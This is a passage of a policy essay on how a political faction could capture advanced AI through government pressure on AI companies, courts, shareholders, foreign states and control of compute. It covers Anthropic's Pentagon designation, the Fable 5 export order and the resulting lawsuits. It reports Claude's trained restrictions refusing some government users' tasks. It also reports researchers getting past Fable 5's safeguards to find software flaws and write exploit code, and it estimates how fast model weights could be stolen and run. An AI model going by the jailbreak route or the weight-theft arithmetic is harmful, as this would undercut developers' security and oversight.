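Hegseth had other suppliers. Axios reported that by mid-February OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary user restrictions for work on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Officials then wanted them to accept the "all lawful purposes" standard on classified systems as well.

xAI accepted first. A defence official confirmed its deal on 23 February, before Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum, and xAI did not comment (Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026)). OpenAI followed on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment, and Google in late April. The terms differ, as far as the companies, officials and reporters have disclosed them:

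| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | No known limit |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight | No known limit |
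| **Safety filters** | OpenAI runs them | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Unknown |

OpenAI kept the most limits on how the military could use its models. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the military can reach the models only through the cloud, so they can't run on a drone, and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. On 2 March OpenAI added the explicit wording on surveillance, and the department confirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies could not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

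Some of OpenAI's limits depend on rules that the executive branch can change. The weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and Hegseth could revise department policy. The privacy clause cites Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work. A president can amend that order without Congress. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand now. However, the published clauses specify a particular version only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

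Google's limits are weaker. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that the wording on surveillance and weapons does not legally bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government use. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undermine its promises. Google also agreed that it has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

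But in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the public learned of this only in April, when Bloomberg reported it on the day Google extended its contract to classified networks. Google doesn't seem to have suffered for withdrawing, perhaps partly because it didn't criticise the Pentagon in public, or because it was about to agree to something the Pentagon wanted more.

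In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. The department said it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor. Using several vendors is sensible purchasing, but the next company to refuse will also have less leverage than Anthropic did when Claude was the only model on the classified systems.

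### What employees could change

The employees' letter that urged Google and OpenAI to keep Anthropic's two limits gathered nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). Some employees of both companies also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned from OpenAI over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The surveillance wording of 2 March came only days after the original agreement, so the protests probably helped to produce it, but they did not make OpenAI withdraw from the deal.

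Google's employees achieved less. More than 600 of them asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, and the number later grew to about a thousand. Google went ahead with the deal anyway. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent it and called it shameful.

In 2018 protests persuaded Google not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why staff have less influence now. Layoffs have made people cautious, and managers think AI may replace some engineers. After Maven, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. And in 2026 its leaders could point out that competitors had already accepted similar terms.

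Many of Google's staff didn't know about the negotiations, because the company never clearly announced them. Employees can only resist what they know about, and a faction would be more careful about secrecy than Google was. In a classified national project, most staff would know even less about how others were using their work.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

In February the Pentagon asked Anthropic to sign a contract. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, by contrast, was a legal order, and Anthropic obeyed it that evening.

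Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the letter arrived, called the order a misunderstanding.

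The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. A group of cybersecurity leaders urged the government to reverse the order, and export control experts questioned whether the government had the authority to issue it, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Anthropic believed the order was mistaken and had outside support, but it still complied. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so defying such an order is far riskier than turning down a contract.

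Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to get its models back on the market. It built a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised government evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It also promised computing power for government research, dedicated teams for shared priorities, and access to its reports on malicious users before publication.

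Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to steps such as proactively finding and fixing security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. He also said publicly that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Most of these commitments are ordinary safety cooperation, and Anthropic says that some continue work it was already doing. None lets officials decide how Anthropic trains a model. But the company made them while its best products were off the market, so it is hard to tell how many Anthropic would have offered freely. Anthropic had also said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected to the way Commerce had done it.

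### Voluntary review and government shareholdings

Ten days before the Fable letter, Trump signed an order that seemed to promise a lighter approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials.

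This is accommodation, meaning that a company gives the government what it asks for without being legally required to. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to government testing in 2024, under President Joe Biden, so fear of Trump does not fully explain their participation. But after 12 June every developer knew that officials had another way to stop a release.

As with the Mythos 5 exemptions, a president could try to steer the strongest models to allies by influencing the list of trusted partners. The company would still have a say, which it would not have in a national project.

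Companies have also accepted the government as a shareholder almost voluntarily. In August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, over his past investments in Chinese companies. Two weeks later, after the two had met, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded but mostly not paid out. Trump said afterwards that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

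Under the terms Intel announced, the government would have no board seat or special right to information and would vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives a faction very little direct control. The way the government obtained it is more worrying, because the president got Intel to hand over shares within weeks of publicly threatening its chief executive's position. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 would be about half as large in percentage terms, but it would bring the government closer to a company that trains advanced models, which Intel doesn't do.

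### Telephone companies, Yahoo and Apple

Officials made the most legally doubtful of these requests after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' international calls and emails, along with telephone records in bulk, without the court orders the law normally required. AT&T and other large telephone companies helped the NSA collect this data.

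According to a 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the companies received letters saying that the president had authorised the surveillance programme and that the attorney general considered it lawful. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of the programme. For less than 60 days, the assurance came from the president's White House counsel instead, and the surveillance continued. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. In 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over their help.

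Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, refused the NSA's request. The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, then its chief executive, said that Nacchio had asked whether the NSA had a warrant or other court approval, and had refused when he learned that it didn't. While defending himself against insider trading charges, Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. No court established whether that claim was true, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

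Yahoo challenged an order to hand over customers' communications under a new statute that allowed collection without individual warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ruled against it in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to comply in May. It lost its appeal in August, and the public did not learn which company had brought the case until 2013.

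In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed PRISM, a programme begun in 2007 through which the NSA obtained data from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and Yahoo. The companies said they handed over data only when the law required it, so PRISM is mainly evidence that companies obey legal orders.

In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple had already handed over data it held, but it refused to build a tool that could weaken the security of other phones. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies supported Apple in court. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to obey.

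Apple's distinction between handing over data and building something new matters for AI, because a secret loyalty would take new engineering work. Yahoo may not have drawn the same line. Reuters reported in October 2016 that it had secretly written a program the year before to search all its customers' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence officials. Executives had not told the company's security team, which found the program within weeks and at first thought that hackers had installed it. The head of security then resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading. If Reuters was right, the company that had fought in court in 2008 gave in quietly seven years later, and its security team could not stop it.

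### Lawful requests and unlawful ones

By May 2026, eight companies had accepted some version of the Pentagon's clause and one had refused. If five companies each had an 8/9 chance of giving in to a faction, independently of the others, a faction that needed all five would succeed 55% of the time, and a faction that needed just one would almost always succeed.

The eight acceptances are weak evidence of what any of these companies would do if it knew that a request was part of a seizure of power. The companies agreed to sell software for lawful purposes to a department entitled to buy it. Even Anthropic, which refused, was willing to support offensive cyber operations and intelligence work. An executive who thinks such work reasonable may still refuse to help a president cancel an election.

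Companies might not know whether a government request is lawful. During a national emergency, the telephone companies got letters assuring them that the president's programme was lawful, and they could not easily consult anyone outside the government because the programme was secret. A faction with access to official stationery could send similar letters. It would be useful for an AI company to ask, as Nacchio reportedly did, whether a court had approved the request, since a faction in the executive branch can't grant a judge's approval itself. Asking this wouldn't catch every abuse, because much legitimate military work doesn't need court approval.

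The public record probably makes companies look more resistant to government pressure than they are. Anthropic's refusal was news around the world within hours, whereas the telephone companies' help stayed secret for four years and PRISM for about six. Companies that comply seldom publicise it, and the law may forbid them to. Refusals can stay hidden too, as Yahoo's did for five years and Google's withdrawal from the drone contest did for two months. If a company refuses privately and the official gives up, there is no court case to reveal it. But refusals are more likely than compliance to lead to a lawsuit or a leak, so the public record probably misses more compliance than refusals.

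The known refusals rarely kept the government from getting what it wanted. The NSA had other telephone companies, the FBI found another way into the phone, and the Pentagon signed up eight suppliers. When the government had no alternative, as with the email of Yahoo's customers, a court made the company comply. These examples support the worry that separate companies give little protection against a faction that needs only one of them.

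A faction that wanted a monopoly on the best models could pursue it without a holdout's cooperation, by trying to stop that company from serving anyone else. The Fable 5 order came close to doing that for 18 days, though nothing suggests that the officials behind it wanted a monopoly. The order affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including a president's opponents, and officials would have needed some other legal power to stop it.

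## Whether courts, owners and other countries can stop a takeover

When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, the company could sue. It had customers and property to lose, free speech rights, and enough money to hire good lawyers. A national AI project would have no separate owner. If a president told its director to build a tool for spying on political opponents, the director could object or resign but could hardly sue, because the Justice Department normally represents federal bodies in court and answers to the same president. Merging private labs into a national project would therefore seem to remove a legal defence that companies have now. How much that matters depends on who else could sue over misuse of the project, and on whether a company's lawsuit would succeed in time.

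### Who could sue a national project

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, meaning they can show that the defendant has harmed them, or is about to, in a way a court order could put right. A company that has lost contracts can show this easily, but people who suspect a secret project of spying on them often can't.

The lawsuits over the National Security Agency's surveillance after 2001 show how secrecy can block a legal challenge. After *The New York Times* revealed the programme, a group of lawyers, journalists and scholars sued, and in August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled in their favour. An appeals court dismissed the case the following July because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had listened to them, as any proof was secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to reject a challenge to the surveillance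 law that Congress passed afterwards.

Other possible plaintiffs have similar problems. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer couldn't sue to make the Central Intelligence Agency publish its spending, and accepted that perhaps nobody could. Individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a loss of power that affects the whole institution. A full chamber has a better chance, but only if a majority votes to sue. A defendant prosecuted with evidence from the project would have standing, but might never learn where the evidence came from.

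The project's engineers would know the most, but a director could remove a troublesome engineer from classified work by withdrawing their security clearance. Courts have mostly refused to review such decisions since a 1988 case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

A plaintiff with standing could still be denied evidence, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information from a trial if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians who had died in a military plane crash. The justices let the Air Force withhold its accident report without any judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance but no secret equipment.

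Secrecy would hinder companies too. One of the two laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic lets the government limit what it discloses about a designation, and bars court review when it does. Lawfare found several ways around the bar, including an argument that it covers only the decision to withhold information. Still, a company at least knows what officials asked of it and what they did when it refused, while the victims of a misused national project might know neither.

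### What a president can lawfully take

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies went to court within hours. On 9 April, one judge declined to intervene. Another, David Pine, ruled against the government on 29 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day. The Supreme Court heard the case in mid-May and ruled for the companies on 2 June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills at once, after the government had held them for 55 days.

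The Court held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, even in wartime. Truman had neither, and in 1947 Congress had declined to give presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes. Judges still rely on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. A president who wanted an AI company would therefore do better to stretch an existing statute than to claim a power of his own.

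The *Youngstown* precedent is one of the strongest protections AI companies have, and an owner with standing had to bring the case. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, and once he gave them back, he no longer controlled any steel production. A faction that held an AI company for that long could copy its model weights and keep the copies after giving the company back.

The companies sued Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, because courts usually give orders to a president's subordinates rather than to the president. This works if the subordinate obeys the judge over the president. In a national project, the judge would depend on a director whom the president could dismiss. As AI takes over more of the work, a judge would also have fewer people to give orders to.

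The Defense Production Act is the statute most likely to be stretched beyond its intended use. It lets a president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Wilful refusal can bring a year in prison. The 1950 version also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

No court has decided whether the act could force a company to drop its limits on how the military uses a model. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied Claude without the two limits. The government could have replied that only the contract would change, not the product. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the limits on the military's version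 were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, which gives the government's argument some support. An order to train a secret loyalty into a new model would be much harder to justify under the act.

Emergency laws give a president further powers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. This might include some dealings of a company with foreign investors. A 1934 communications law lets a president take control of wire communications during a war or the threat of one, though nobody has tested whether that covers a data centre. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice both chambers need two-thirds majorities.

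Courts can limit these powers, though sometimes slowly. In February 2025, Trump began using the 1977 emergency powers act to impose tariffs. Importers paid them for a year before the Supreme Court ruled, in February 2026, that the act doesn't authorise tariffs.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. This discourages an honest government from nationalising a leading AI company, since the bill would be far larger than the record sum Anthropic raised in November by selling only some of its shares. It would discourage a faction much less, because taxpayers would pay. The requirement also rarely prevents a taking. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, but that an owner generally can't block an authorised taking if it can sue for compensation later. A company whose property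 the government takes under a valid law should therefore expect money. To get the property back, it would normally have to show that no law allowed the taking, as the steel companies did.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Lawfare traces the first, section 3252, to a foreign intelligence service getting malware into the Defense Department's classified networks on a USB drive. Congress passed the section in 2011 to cover the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert military systems, as Just Security explains. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do so, and adds the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California.

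| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the measures |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures challenged in California, effective 2 April |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears the case |
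| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin's August ruling dealt with section 3252, Trump's order to every agency, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

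Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage, since Hegseth had also threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and negotiations had continued after the designation. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic would have backdoor access to its models once they were in military systems. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining justification was the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, which Lin found was based on the company's criticism.

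Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose his wider boycott. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever supplier it likes.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, disagreed with her. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

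That uncertainty was central to the ruling in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Media reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding.

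The majority read the 2018 law broadly. On this reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product by controlling how it works, and can "deny" its use by refusing to allow a particular use. The supplier doesn't need a hostile motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

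The majority also rejected the constitutional claims, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. The Pentagon had claimed urgency and skipped the usual advance notice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered any mistake in skipping it harmless, because Anthropic got the supporting material on 19 March and could then respond. Hegseth rejected the company's objections on 3 June, three months after designating it.

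Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the law dealt with deliberate subversion through deception. Anthropic had openly enforced limits written into its contracts, so in her view it was not a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

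The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, a narrower statute. Lin was also judging a boycott that covered work unrelated to the military, while the D.C. Circuit was judging an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. A judge could reasonably find the boycott retaliatory and the exclusion lawful. The courts did differ in how much they trusted the government's explanation. For example, Lin gave little weight to the prompts Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

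By 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse expected that it would, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. Leon Panetta, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, is among the outsiders urging the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

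According to the law firm Jones Walker, the government had appealed against the March suspension in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. A final judgment normally replaces such a temporary order, so the government would have to appeal against the August ruling to overturn it.

### What the rulings mean for a faction

Lin's ruling suggests that courts can stop a president from ruining a company that refuses him. Her order took effect 34 days after Trump and Hegseth announced the measures. The administration complied, removing the labels and allowing government employees and contractors to use Claude again, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. A director of a national project who refused the same demand could not have brought that case.

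But Anthropic had unusually good evidence of retaliation. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company in public, and emails from Hegseth's department contradicted their stated reasons. A more careful faction would give a routine security explanation from the start, which would make retaliation much harder to prove.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the barrier look weaker. It lets the Pentagon treat an honest, open refusal as a security risk, which gives every supplier more reason to accept the department's terms. Anthropic also waited 200 days for a decision while the exclusion stayed in force. When the court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. The faction most likely to attempt a capture might well act during a war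 too, or start one.

Neither ruling was about an order to hand over a model or build something for a faction. *Youngstown* is closer, and the Supreme Court might again rule for the owner.

Companies can also decide not to sue. In 2025 Trump issued orders punishing several large law firms for their clients, lawyers or past cases. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals with him, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work, even though they understood their rights better than almost any AI company would.

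Anthropic chose to negotiate over the export order that took its newest models off the market in June. The order arrived by letter at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday, and by Monday company representatives were meeting officials in Washington, according to *AI #173*, a weekly newsletter. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agency decisions. Negotiation got the models back on the market in 18 days, in return for commitments from Anthropic.

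A faction pressing five companies could face five lawsuits before different judges, and the first company to win would give the others an argument to use. Its victory may not protect them directly, because *Trump v. CASA* (2025) generally bars judges from issuing injunctions to protect people who aren't part of the lawsuit. All the cases could also end up before the same Supreme Court, so they would not be fully independent.

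### What owners can do

Shareholders own an AI company, but its directors decide most of what a faction would ask for. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are incorporated in Delaware, where judges rarely second-guess directors who have informed themselves and acted in good faith. A board can, without asking shareholders, accept an "any lawful use" clause, give officials early access to new models or sell the government a minority stake. It needs their vote to merge the company or sell substantially all of its assets. Shareholders would therefore get a vote if a government tried to absorb the company with the board's agreement, but not on most of the earlier steps.

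Directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even for profit. A board that understood it was helping to overthrow the government would have no defence. But directors could probably show good faith if they had a letter from the attorney general saying the work was lawful. Telephone companies relied on such letters after 2001.

Shareholders who object can ask a court to let them sue on the company's behalf, but they must first demand that the board act or show that asking would be pointless. In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI, they can also sue directors for ignoring the company's public purpose if together they hold 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has let companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX would be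 worth tens of billions of dollars.

The bailout of the insurer AIG shows how little a shareholder lawsuit may achieve against a government. In September 2008 the government took almost 80% of AIG in return for an $85 billion loan. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued in 2011, but AIG's board decided not to join the case. In 2015 a judge ruled that the government had taken the shares illegally but awarded Starr nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, so Starr couldn't pursue it after AIG's board had chosen not to.

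Delaware's business court can work much faster. When Elon Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter in July 2022, the court scheduled a trial for October, and he completed the purchase before it began. Three months would still be too slow to stop most captures, and shareholders would have to know about a capture to sue over it. Listed companies must normally disclose important agreements within four business days, but securities rules excuse them from publishing classified information.

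Investors can also sell their shares. A falling share price might worry directors, but it can't stop a chief executive who controls most of the votes. Investors might even buy if capture made the company the government's favoured supplier. Owners who could replace the board quickly would be the most useful. At Meta and SpaceX, only the chief executive can do that, so other shareholders can't stop him if he is the one attempting the takeover. But if a president were attempting it, an owner such as Musk could refuse to cooperate without worrying that other investors would remove him.

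A national project would have no shareholders, but losing them would matter less than losing a company's own ability to sue, because shareholders seem too slow and too poorly informed to do much to prevent a takeover.

### How far other countries can help

American AI companies have some of their staff, computers and customers outside the United States. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. If the American government tried to merge it into a national project, British ministers could review the deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers AI companies and lets ministers block or reverse a change of control. Staff in London could also refuse to cooperate and turn to British employment law and courts for protection. But Alphabet could still run models from its American data centres, so a British order could protect the London company without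 stopping a faction from using what the company had already developed.

The June export order showed how quickly a president can shut out foreigners, including a company's own employees. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, an essay written two weeks later, cites loose estimates that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's staff were foreign. A faction that expected these employees to object could cut off their access without firing anyone. A national project would probably exclude most of them from the start, because American security clearances normally require citizenship.

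American law also applies to data that American companies store abroad. Microsoft spent more than four years fighting a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The Supreme Court was still considering the case in March 2018 when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over customer data they control wherever they keep it. If an AI company rents a data centre abroad from an American cloud provider, American officials may therefore be able to get its files from the provider. European privacy law might forbid the transfer, and the provider would then have to break one law or the other.

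A copy of the model in a foreign data centre could do more to prevent a monopoly than to prevent misuse. A faction would need only one copy to misuse the model, and it could get that in the United States. To keep the model from everyone else, it would also have to shut down the foreign copy, which the host country could refuse to allow. The copy would have to be there already, because sending the weights abroad could be a crime once Washington had restricted exports of the model. Companies that serve foreign customers from local data centres keep released models there, but their newest, unreleased models are more likely to be in the United States.

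Foreign regulators have less influence over government uses of AI than over commercial ones. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about widely used models and restrict their sale, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The threat of losing European customers might persuade a company's leader to stop, but it would have little effect on a president who had already barred exports to those customers.

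Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could block exports to an American faction, whether it had captured a company or a national project. Chips already installed would keep working, so this would slow a faction that needed years to consolidate power but do little against one that needed weeks. The two governments would also have to recognise the capture, agree that it was illegitimate and risk a confrontation with the United States, which both depend on for their defence.

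## What changes when compute and models are held in one place

A court order or an export ban stops a faction only if the people who run the machines obey it. Whoever has custody of the compute and the weights can act before any legal dispute is settled.

If a president orders a company to search Americans' messages with its best model, nothing happens until somebody opens an account, assigns chips to the job and loads the messages, even if the order is legally binding. Each of those people is a decision point, meaning a person or body whose refusal would stop or delay a capture. A faction with custody of the chips and the model could start the search the same afternoon. It could also shut other people out, for example by cancelling the accounts of a newspaper, a court or an opposition party. An order can't do that unless the company complies. The June order against Fable 5 kept people from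 using the model only because Anthropic switched it off.

### The site, the passwords and the weights

Custody has three layers: control of the site, administrative control of the machines, and possession of the weights. Different people can hold each layer.

A faction that holds only the site can stop other people's work but can't do much of its own. Soldiers who know nothing about AI can seize the site, lock the engineers out and cut the power, but they can't make the machines do anything new. Engineers elsewhere might also log in and wipe the disks or delete the encryption keys. Cutting the outside connection would prevent that, but it would also disconnect all remote users, including the faction's allies.

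Administrators decide who has an account, which jobs run and which model the machines load. To control these things, a faction needs skilled staff, or at least their passwords and some help. The administrators don't always work for the model's developer, because some cloud companies sell access to a developer's model on chips they manage themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns and uses AI compute, says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that the developer may then be unable to move those chips to its own research.

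Model weights are the easiest part of an AI project to steal. The best openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Copying that much over a 1-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. Developers can slow a thief by capping how fast data leaves their systems, as Anthropic has done since 2025.

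The thief then needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. The thief would probably need 16, because manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight. A competent engineer could get an openly published model running on two such servers fairly quickly. A company's private model might also need software that the company has never released.

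A faction could run one copy of the model on 16 chips, but it would need a data center campus for mass surveillance or for the huge AI workforce in Forethought's scenarios. Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, to have the computing power of about 820,000 H100s by late June 2026. That would be enough to run about 51,000 copies at 16 chips each. A faction would also need a large site to train a new model, because Barnett says training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

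An unskilled faction would do best to capture a model that is already running, because an officer with an account on a classified network can use it just by typing. Administrators might notice and close the account, so the officer would want the support of the administrators' boss. In a national project, every administrator might ultimately have the same boss.

### Who holds the private compute

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

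The table shows how much computing power the leading developers were using in December 2025, measured by the number of H100 chips that would provide it, and who mainly owned it. The usage figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the ownership information comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Computing power used | Main owners of the hardware |
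|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

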